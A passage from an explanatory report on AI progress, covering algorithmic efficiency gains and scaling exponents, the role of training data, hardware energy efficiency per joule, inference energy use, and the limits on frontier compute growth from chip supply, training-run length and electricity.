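If the structure of the text sets the exponent, a better optimiser or network design can lower the curve but not make it steeper. Liu and Gore make almost the same prediction for a different reason, because most new methods leave the mechanisms in their theory unchanged. On either view, an old and a new method have reducible losses of A_old/C^α and A_new/C^α, and the compute-equivalent gain is

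gain = (A_old/A_new)^(1/α)

With Chinchilla's exponent of 0.154, a method that lowers the reducible loss by 10% at every scale has about the same effect as doubling the compute, whether the training run is small or large.

If the new method also has a larger exponent, the gain grows with the compute C that it uses:

gain ∝ C^(α_new/α_old − 1)

If a method raised the scaling exponent from 0.15 to 0.20, its efficiency gain would grow 2.2-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. Such a method could give no gain at 10²⁰ FLOP and a 100-fold gain at 10²⁶ FLOP.

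Early results suggest that training methods can change the exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues found a model-size exponent on real text of about 0.35 with the usual rule for setting initial parameters and learning rates, and about 0.50 with another rule. But the two sets of runs also differed in context length and batch size, and all the models were small. A direct test would need to compare two very different methods on the same data, with careful tuning.

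### What single changes are worth

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the gains to particular inventions. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
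|---|---|
| Rescaling numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of token positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Choice among three common learning-rate schedules | less than 1.05 |

Multiplying the separately measured efficiency gains from four post-2017 changes gives a factor of 3.55, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four at once, the difference was only a factor of 1.33. This is probably because an old component does more harm in a model whose other parts suit its replacement than it did in its original setting. Testing each change separately would then count part of the same gain more than once.

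These changes also barely changed the slope, and neither did changing the optimiser. The transformer with the four older components had a compute exponent of 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern one. Gundlach and colleagues treat all these gains as independent of scale. That assumption is reasonable over the range they tested, but even a difference of 0.004 in the exponent would nearly double the gain between 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOP.

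### From LSTMs to transformers

The long short-term memory network (LSTM) was the usual design for language models before the transformer. It processes text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier tokens, while a transformer can compare a token directly with any earlier one. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with up to 29 million on the same web text. For each design, they tuned the learning rate, subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a power law to the best results.

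The LSTM's exponent was 0.067 and the transformer's was 0.093. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. By the formula above, every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute makes its advantage about 2.4 times larger. Both designs learned from the same text, so the data alone did not set the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite a similar result for speech models, though other studies found that changing the architecture hardly changed the exponent.

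Better settings might close part of the LSTM's gap with the transformer. Researchers have spent years tuning transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs. They did adjust some settings in the LSTM's favor. For example, they removed dropout, a method of preventing overfitting, which raised the LSTM's loss in their tests, and they used one layer after finding that two did worse. But they trained the LSTM with corrections that reached back only 32 tokens, while the transformer could use 128, and this may have made the LSTM's curve flatter.

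### Stretching the curves to 2023

To estimate the gains at larger scales, Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. Their largest transformer used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND rule, so the lines extend to about 65,000 times that much compute.

They also included the change from Kaplan's advice on splitting a training budget to Chinchilla's. They did not test this change but calculated it, by putting both splits into Chinchilla's published formula and comparing the compute needed for the same loss. Their equation gives:

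| Training compute under Kaplan's split (FLOP) | Gain from switching to Chinchilla's split |
|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |
| 10²⁶ | 130 |

The gain grows because, under Kaplan's rule, the amount of training text falls further short as models get bigger. Developers mostly avoided the mistake shown in the last two rows, since they had the Chinchilla recommendations before runs reached 10²⁶ FLOP. Even GPT-3 did not follow Kaplan's rule exactly. For its actual size and amount of text, the same formula gives a possible gain of about 3.

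Altogether, the extrapolation gives a gain of 3,360 times over an LSTM at 2023 scale:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer with Kaplan's split | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes treated as independent of scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated using logarithms because the factors multiply. The first two changes together account for 88%. These figures come from the paper's current version. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the paper, gave the same two changes 91% when it announced an earlier version. That figure was extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the group's figure for 2025.

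The total is much less certain than the shares. If the difference between the LSTM's and transformer's exponents is 25% smaller or larger, and the curves match the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. If the exponents change without the curves being fixed to the data, the total ranges from 17 to 2.16 million, but the predicted losses also change where measurements exist. In both tests, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain.

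Gundlach and colleagues compare the 3,360-fold gain with the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that they take from the study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. The second figure is 6.5 times the first. The comparison only weakly supports the extrapolation, because the estimate from Ho and colleagues is so wide that almost any total in the thousands would look consistent with it. If the required compute halves every 8 months, the gain reaches 22,000-fold in under ten years and about 93,000-fold in eleven. If it halves every 22 months, the slow end of their range, the gain over eleven years is only 64-fold.

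Mixture of experts may raise the share of efficiency gains that depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assume it gives a constant twofold gain, based on earlier studies. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* objects that newer work finds a larger gain that grows with compute, such as the sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP that Tian and colleagues predicted. Another study estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Although the two estimates differ in size, both studies find that larger runs benefit more.

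### Progress measured against an old baseline

When an efficiency gain depends on scale, its yearly growth depends on which older method it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same methods, each trained with more compute than the last. They assume that these models are always twice as efficient as dense transformers. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs, however, grows by about 63% a year, because transformers improve faster than LSTMs as compute increases.

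Suppose the first model in the series has a gain of 100 over an LSTM:

| Years later | Gain over a dense transformer | Gain over an LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 163 |
| 3 | 2 | 433 |
| 5 | 2 | 1,150 |

Although nobody invented anything in those five years, a researcher who uses LSTMs as the baseline would report an 11.5-fold improvement, while one who uses dense transformers would report none. Both calculations are correct, but only the second measures what a developer who already uses transformers has gained.

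This affects the yearly rates estimated by fitting capability to compute and date. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used models going back to 2012 and a formula that holds the exponents constant. If the transformer has a steeper curve, its growing advantage can appear in the fit as progress over time. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at a fixed 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain from better methods may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold they assume for ten years of Moore's law.

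Forethought uses the paper's earlier figures to compare efficiency gains from 2017 to 2025 with and without growth in compute. With growth, efficiency improved 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it improved 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of that improvement came from replacing the LSTM.

Scale also affects which methods researchers discover. An invention that looks useless in a small test may become valuable at 10²⁵ FLOP, but only a developer with enough compute can find out. A halt in compute growth would hold back both the discovery and the use of new methods. Forethought points out that larger runs could make it worthwhile to use methods that nobody has yet had reason to try, so slow efficiency gains at 10¹⁸ FLOP do not show what developers would find at 10²⁷. That uncertainty matters for forecasts in which AI systems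 automate AI research with a fixed supply of chips.

These results describe pretraining loss. Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning probably depend on scale too, since a weak model solves too few problems to learn from. But nobody has measured how the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute.

### Better data or better models?

Epoch AI's estimate implies an efficiency gain of at least 32-fold between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. Both are transformers, so replacing the LSTM cannot explain it. Correcting GPT-3's balance between model size and training data accounts for a factor of about 3, and the changes that Gundlach and colleagues treat as independent of scale bring this to about 8. Reasoning training, better data, or a larger gain from mixture of experts could explain the remaining factor of 4 or more.

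In September 2026, researchers tested the contribution of data in an experiment that Gundlach and colleagues cite. They chose a public model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The text collections ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and was filtered by a trained classifier. The researchers trained combinations of recipe and text with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and looked for the best model size at each compute budget. They compared the combinations by average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

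At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed for the same score by a factor of 12.0, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The researchers concluded that the two gains were mostly independent, because adding a model effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. But if the gains were fully independent, changing both would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 44. The measured reduction was a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. This suggests considerable overlap, although noisy scores may account for some of the difference.

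The choice of tests also favours some kinds of text. The Pile, which includes research papers, code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText on these questions about ordinary English, but a coding test might rank them differently. The researchers tuned mainly the learning rate, so a recipe that needed other settings could look worse than it is. They also left out synthetic data and new text from paid experts.

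The experiment's most important limitation is its small scale. A small model can store little of its training text, so removing poor text helps it a great deal. A large model can learn from more of the text, and strict filtering may mean training it repeatedly on what is left. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until using all the text was best. Some model changes are worth little at 10¹⁹ FLOP because their benefit is to keep very large runs from breaking down or to let them use long texts. Both effects would make data look more important in this experiment than it is for a frontier developer.

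Comparisons of released models support a broader argument that better data drives the gains. Alibaba's Qwen 3 uses nearly the same architecture as Llama 2 but performs far better, and its training text has much more material resembling the mathematics, coding and knowledge questions in benchmarks. On this view, much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is more like coaching a student for an exam. AI companies' heavy spending on expert-written examples fits this argument, but the comparison does not isolate data quality, because Qwen 3 trained on 36 trillion tokens and Llama 2 on 2 trillion. Models of equal size therefore also differ 18-fold in training compute.

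Loss and test scores can lead to different conclusions about the value of better text. If one model trains on ordinary web pages and another on textbooks, the first may predict web pages better while the second answers more exam questions correctly. A study that measures loss on web pages would then find that the textbooks made training less efficient, while a study based on exam scores would find the opposite. For this reason, Gundlach and colleagues did not compare datasets, so their 3,360-fold figure cannot show how much improvements in data have contributed to capability.

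Alex Fogelson, a coauthor, made a similar point to readers who had attributed the gap between the paper's total and the 22,000-fold estimate to data. He replied that the paper does not claim that data fills that gap, or that its results explain capability improvements more broadly.

Distillation may also help explain falling inference costs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts the estimate that inference efficiency improves about threefold a year but attributes most of that gain to distillation.

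## How much more computation does each unit of energy buy?

Better methods reduce the number of FLOP a developer needs for a given result. Hardware energy efficiency, measured in FLOP per joule, determines how much electricity those FLOP take. It has grown by about a third a year, much more slowly than most estimates of software progress.

### From a chip's specifications to gigawatt-hours

NVIDIA rates its Blackwell Ultra chip at 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit FLOP per second, with a maximum power of 1,400 watts. Dividing speed by power gives 3.6 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. NVIDIA also lists a "sparse" speed twice as high, but it doesn't apply to ordinary training because it requires the parameters to contain zeros in a pattern that lets the chip skip half the work.

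Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A run of that size on Blackwell Ultra chips would need:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peak efficiency | 5 × 10¹⁵ / 1,400 | 3.6 × 10¹² FLOP per joule |
| At 40% utilisation | × 0.4 | 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule |
| Energy for the chips | 5 × 10²⁶ / (1.4 × 10¹²) | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, or 97 GWh |
| Other processors, memory and networking | × 1.4 | 136 GWh |
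| Cooling and power conversion | × 1.1 | 150 GWh |

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* uses the same 40% utilisation figure, and the last two multipliers are round assumptions. Together, about 14,000 American households use 150 GWh of electricity in a year.

Judging by DeepSeek-V3's published figures, 40% utilization may be too high an assumption for 8-bit training. Its pretraining used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 2.66 million chip-hours, which is 17% of the peak 8-bit speed of its Nvidia Hopper chips. At 17%, the run in the table would use about 350 GWh. The calculation also assumes that chips always draw full power, which overstates the energy somewhat.

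Power figures for a whole site include the overheads, which would otherwise have to be guessed. Colossus had a peak of 2 × 10²⁰ 16-bit FLOP per second and needed about 300 megawatts, or 1,500 watts per chip. NVIDIA specifies a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 chips for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

| Site and number format | Peak FLOP per joule | Energy for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation |
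|---|---|---|
| Colossus, 16-bit | 6.7 × 10¹¹ | 520 GWh |
| Colossus, 8-bit | 1.3 × 10¹² | 260 GWh |
| Rubin site, 16-bit | 1.6 × 10¹² | 220 GWh |
| Rubin site, 8-bit | 7.0 × 10¹² | 50 GWh |
| Rubin site, 4-bit | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 25 GWh |

The Colossus rows use outside estimates of a working site, while the Rubin rows use a vendor's specification for a design. The first and last rows differ by a factor of 21. Newer hardware at the same precision accounts for a factor of 2.4, and using numbers with fewer bits accounts for the remaining factor of nearly 9.

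### How fast efficiency has improved

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* measured energy efficiency as peak 16-bit speed divided by peak power, for systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened. Between 2019 and 2025, efficiency grew by a factor of 1.34 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 1.43. At that rate, the same calculation takes about 25% less energy each year, and efficiency doubles every 2.4 years.

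Epoch AI reported in 2024 that the energy efficiency of individual chips was growing 40% a year, doubling every two years. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was 26% a year, a doubling every three years. Over a decade, the slower rate gives a tenfold gain and the faster one a 29-fold gain.

The figures for sites and chips are not fully independent, because where owners had not reported a site's power, the supercomputer study estimated it from the number and type of chips. It assumed that chips always take the same share of the computers' total power. Efficiency jumped whenever a new chip arrived. Improvements in cooling and power conversion contributed less than 5% a year, and little remains to gain there because almost all the electricity entering a modern data centre already reaches the computers.

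The whole-site figures above imply that computation per unit of energy grew 1.24 times a year for 16-bit arithmetic and 1.5 times a year for 8-bit over the roughly four years between Hopper and Rubin. The 16-bit rate is at the bottom of the range in the supercomputer study. Whether hardware is now improving more slowly or faster than before therefore depends on the number format.

### Transistors, number formats and specialised circuits

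*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* treats efficiency as a product of factors for the silicon, the number format, the model's architecture and the wider system, with the caveat that these factors interact. Most of the gains used to come from the silicon. Switching a transistor takes energy proportional to its capacitance times the square of the voltage, so halving its dimensions and voltage together cuts the energy to an eighth. This pattern of shrinking both, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s because transistors running at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. Smaller transistors still save energy, but much less with each generation.

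Hopper and Blackwell use closely related versions of the same manufacturing process, so comparing them shows what Nvidia gained without much help from smaller transistors. NVIDIA's published speeds and maximum power give:

| Chip | Maximum power | 8-bit FLOP per joule | 4-bit FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 700 W | 2.9 × 10¹² | – |
| Blackwell | 1,200 W | 4.2 × 10¹² | 8.3 × 10¹² |
| Blackwell Ultra | 1,400 W | 3.6 × 10¹² | 10.7 × 10¹² |

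Blackwell has 2.6 times as many transistors as Hopper and 2.5 times the 8-bit speed, so nearly all of the extra speed comes from using more silicon. Blackwell Ultra is no faster than Blackwell at 8 bits and can draw more power, but it is 50% faster at 4 bits. From Hopper to Blackwell Ultra, operations per joule rose by only a quarter at 8 bits, but a developer who also switched from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers got 3.75 times as many.

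Rubin continues this trend. According to NVIDIA's specifications, 8-bit arithmetic runs 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit on Rubin, up from twice as fast on Blackwell. Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as Blackwell at 16-bit arithmetic and 3.5 times as fast at 8-bit.

Specialised circuits save energy by doing more work per instruction. A general-purpose processor fetches and decodes an instruction for each small group of numbers, which can take more energy than the arithmetic. Nvidia's tensor cores, introduced with the V100, multiply and add whole blocks of numbers with a single instruction. Epoch AI found that the raw speed of GPUs rose about 20% a year, and that tensor cores and narrower number formats added to those gains.

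Narrower number formats have the least room left for further gains. Developers have gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and now 4, and only two halvings remain before a number is a single bit. Training at 4 bits already raises the loss slightly. The gains from specialised chips also run out once most of the energy goes to multiplying and moving numbers. A chip built around one model design also loses its advantage if developers adopt another. Over the long run, gains will have to come mainly from transistors, wires and memory that use less energy.

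### How far conventional chips can go

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Blackwell Ultra uses 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per 4-bit operation at its peak, enough to erase 33 million bits at the Landauer bound. A 4-bit multiplication does not erase anything like that many bits, so the bound leaves enormous room in principle. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in theory go below it.

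Conventional chips will reach other limits much sooner. They have to charge and discharge wires, and their signals must be strong enough to stand out from thermal noise. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors. They based one estimate on the energy lost in wires and another on the main uses of energy in a chip optimised purely for efficiency. Together these gave a limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. Even at that limit, each operation would use 74,000 times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

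Blackwell Ultra's published 4-bit peak is about 440 times below the limit, a larger gap than the 200-fold one in the earlier comparison, even though the chip is newer. That comparison presumably converted speeds from wider formats, since Hopper has no circuits for 4-bit floating-point numbers. A 440-fold gain would take 21 years at 1.34 times a year, or 28 years at Rubin's 16-bit rate of 1.24. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu aimed to be accurate only to within a factor of ten, and an error that large would move the 21-year estimate by about eight years either way. Their limit already assumes 4-bit numbers, so switching to 4 bits would not raise it. Progress would probably slow well before chips reached the limit.

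### Analogue, neuromorphic and optical hardware

Moving a number from memory to a processor often takes more energy than multiplying it. In-memory computing avoids much of this movement by doing the arithmetic where the parameters are stored. In the analogue version, each memory cell holds a parameter as an electrical conductance. Applying a voltage to a cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, which is the product, and the currents from many cells combine on a shared wire to give the sum.

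In a 2023 *Nature* paper, IBM researchers ran a speech-recognition model of about 45 million parameters on five analogue chips. They reported up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule. That is slightly above Blackwell Ultra's 4-bit peak, and IBM used an older manufacturing process, so the approach has room to improve. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 36,000 times as many parameters as the model IBM ran. Analogue cells are also noisy and drift over time, and converting signals between analogue and digital form uses up part of the energy saved. Rewriting the cells is slow, which makes training a model harder than running a finished one.

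Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons, which stay inactive until they have a signal to send. The chips save energy when most of the network is inactive, but ordinary language models multiply almost every active parameter for every token. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has 1,152 chips and 1.15 billion artificial neurons, and Intel claimed it could perform up to 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. That is about four times Blackwell Ultra's peak 8-bit efficiency, but Intel's figure was for networks with few connections and little activity.

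Optical processors multiply by changing the intensity of light. The company Lightmatter reported in *Nature* in 2025 that its processor had run models for image recognition, language and Atari games. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100. The electronics around the optical parts use energy to convert, store and move the numbers, so efficient multiplication with light is not enough to make the whole computer efficient.

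None of these demonstrations involved training a large language model. They show that alternatives to conventional chips can work on real tasks, but they give little reason to expect a sudden jump in the efficiency of frontier training.

### The brain's 20 watts

The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, which some people take as proof that AI hardware could become thousands of times more efficient. Over 18 years, the brain uses 3.2 MWh. The 150 GWh training run uses about 48,000 times as much.

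This comparison mixes the energy per operation with the number of operations. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse passes on one signal a second and each signal counts as one operation, the brain performs 5 × 10¹² operations per joule, close to Blackwell Ultra's 8-bit peak. But a signal may be equivalent to more than one FLOP. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith considered estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities.

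At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the brain would perform 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule and 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP in 18 years, about as many as DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. The training run then uses about 880 times as many operations as the brain and about 54 times as much energy for each, which multiply to give the 48,000-fold gap. On these numbers, most of the brain's advantage comes from learning with less computation, which better chips alone would not provide.

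How much of the gap comes from energy per operation is very uncertain. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, it achieves 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, which is close to the CMOS limit, and energy per operation accounts for most of the gap. The brain shows that physics allows human-level thinking on 20 watts, but a language model might need more. A developer can also train a model once and copy it as often as it likes, while every person has to learn from the start.

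### How much energy does an answer take?

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) reports Google's measurements of the energy its Gemini assistant used in practice. The median text prompt took 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, about what a brain uses in 43 seconds. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours of this, and the processors and memory that support them used 0.06. The rest went to cooling, power conversion and idle machines kept ready for use. The energy used in the 150 GWh training run would be enough for 625 billion such prompts.

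An older method that counted less equipment gave only 0.10 watt-hours for the same prompts, so figures from different companies are comparable only if they count the same equipment. Google's figure leaves out training. It is also a median, which makes it a poor guide to total energy use. If nine prompts in ten took 0.24 watt-hours and the tenth, a long reasoning task, took 10, the average would be about 1.2, or about five times the median. The figure also doesn't show how many operations Google gets per joule, because that depends on the model's size and the length of the answer.

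*Intelligence per Watt* (2025), by researchers led by Jon Saad-Falcon at Stanford, accounts for answer quality by dividing a model's accuracy by the power it draws. For models small enough to run on a personal computer, this ratio rose 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025 across a million everyday questions. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better hardware a factor of 1.7. The hardware improvement equals a factor of 1.3 a year, close to the trend for supercomputers.

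Intelligence per watt compares accuracy with power rather than energy, so it can favour slower computers. Suppose two computers answer equally accurately, but one draws 100 watts for 10 seconds and the other draws 50 watts for 40 seconds. The second has twice the intelligence per watt but uses twice the energy. The questions were also single requests, so the results do not cover agents that work through many steps.

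### Capacity for running agents

Agents reread long histories of their own work, so a chip needs memory for those histories as well as arithmetic speed. Storing V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters at 4 bits each takes 0.8 terabytes. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, a later version of Hopper with more memory, have 1.1 terabytes in total, which leaves about 41 gigabytes per chip for agents' histories. A rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips has 20.7 terabytes and can share one copy of the model, which leaves about 277 gigabytes per chip. Each Blackwell Ultra chip therefore has nearly seven times as much memory for histories as each H200, but only 2.5 times the 8-bit speed.

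The Inference Performance Index, listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, accounts for this. Using this index, Epoch AI found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the comparison covers all AI chips sold up to the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, and that capacity grew by a factor of 4.2 to 5.1 (90% range). The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each involves 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens. The two Blackwell generations supplied 73% of this capacity but only 50% of peak computing power.

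The index is a calculation of what hardware could do and leaves out software maturity. When Epoch AI checked it against the model Kimi K3, Blackwell Ultra systems achieved about half the predicted throughput. Growth in capacity also includes growth in the number of chips, so it does not measure energy efficiency.

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems, tests energy use more directly. It replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt of measured power while meeting targets for speed. NVIDIA reports that on this test, its Blackwell Ultra racks served up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s. Other ways of measuring the same step from Hopper to Blackwell Ultra give much smaller gains:

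| Measure | Gain per unit of power |
|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit FLOP | 1.25 times |
| Peak FLOP, moving from 8-bit to 4-bit | 3.75 times |
| Epoch AI's index, divided by maximum chip power | 4 times |
| NVIDIA's claim for throughput | 5 times |
| NVIDIA's best result for coding agents | up to 20 times |

The 20-fold figure comes from one large model and one speed target. If older chips can barely meet a target, they can serve only a few agents at that speed, so the ratio becomes very large. A user who accepts slower answers would probably see a smaller gain.

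Epoch AI expects growth in capacity per chip to slow. In its model, a Blackwell Ultra chip in a rack serves eight times as many requests as an H200, but a Rubin chip serves only about 2.2 times as many as a Blackwell Ultra. NVIDIA advertises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt for Rubin, but it compares Rubin with the original Blackwell and uses a different workload.

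## How long can computing power for AI keep growing?

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as developers have bought more chips, switched to better ones and run them for longer. For the largest models, the total increase is 10,000-fold. But the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips for some years, because even the largest still use a small share of it.

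### Where the fivefold growth comes from

| Source | Growth per year | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| More chips in each supercomputer | 1.6 times | 29% |
| Faster chips | 1.6 times | 29% |
| Longer training runs | 1.4 times | 21% |
| Remainder | 1.4 times | 21% |

The first two rates are for machines built since 2019 and come from Epoch AI's supercomputer study, as reported in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. The third comes from 38 frontier language models. Part of the remainder may reflect this difference in data, and developers may also have gained speed by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

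Estimating the growth of training compute from costs gives a similar result. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 each dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance every year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold growth a year, about three-quarters of it from higher spending. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending.

The estimate of fivefold growth has a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. It is least certain for the most recent period, because there is little data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

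### How training can outgrow the supply of chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's working AI chips had the same combined peak speed as about 16 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, they could perform roughly 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year. That is 400 times the compute used in Grok 4's training run, the largest for which Epoch AI has an estimate.

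If training compute grows fivefold a year and the chip supply grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the supply doubles every year. In less than nine years, a single run would need every AI chip in the world for a whole year. Developers will have to slow the growth of their training runs well before then, because they also need chips to run experiments and serve users.

So far, the leading laboratories have grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because its chips also improved, its computing power roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15% to 20% of the chips in operation by the end of that year.

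Epoch AI illustrates how quickly this room for growth could disappear. If two laboratories together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. If the total grows only 2.5-fold a year, the current growth rate of chip sales, they will reach that share in three.

After that, the leading laboratories' computing power can grow only as fast as chip production. For the industry's computing power to keep growing fourfold a year, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year, even if chips continued to offer 49% more performance per dollar each year. Annual capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. Two years of 2.7-fold growth would take it to about $7 trillion. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated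 the economy. Even flat spending would add chips every year, so growth in computing power would probably slow rather than stop.

### How laboratories divide their chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers used in December 2025. The figures include rented chips and leave out those that Google and Meta use for other business:

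| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five medians add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million in operation. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead.

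In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve users and half for research and development, which includes training. In 2024, research and development had the larger share, and most of that share went to experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other laboratories.

This gives developers another way to enlarge a run without more chips. Suppose a laboratory uses half of its chips for users, a third for experiments and a sixth for final training runs. It could make its final runs six times larger by using every chip for them, but it would then have no chips left to serve paying users or to test which methods work at the new scale.

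Serving users already competes with other uses of computing power. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's server capacity was not keeping pace with demand, so paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. Laboratories often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. They lose money on any excess, and customers may leave for a competitor if they buy too little.

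### How long a training run can usefully last

A developer who wants the best possible model on a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start late with better chips and methods. Suppose this progress makes each month of training more productive at a continuous yearly rate g. A run of T years that keeps the chips and methods it started with then produces a result proportional to

T · e^(−gT)

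This is largest when T = 1/g. If software improves threefold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40. The best length is therefore 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's central estimate, whose range is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Frontier training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and on that trend they would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Faster software progress would lower the limit. If software improved tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess for training as a whole, the same formula would put the limit at 4.6 months.

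Once training runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless developers make up the difference. They could add chips during a run, build their clusters faster or spread a run over several sites, but further growth would be more expensive.

### Electricity

The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt of power capacity, enough for roughly a million American homes. Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for computing capacity has grown faster, doubling every seven months, because newer chips perform more operations per joule.

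| Date | Site | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| By November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.5 million |
| October 2027 (planned) | Goodnight (Google DeepMind) | 2.0 million |
| January 2028 (planned) | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million |

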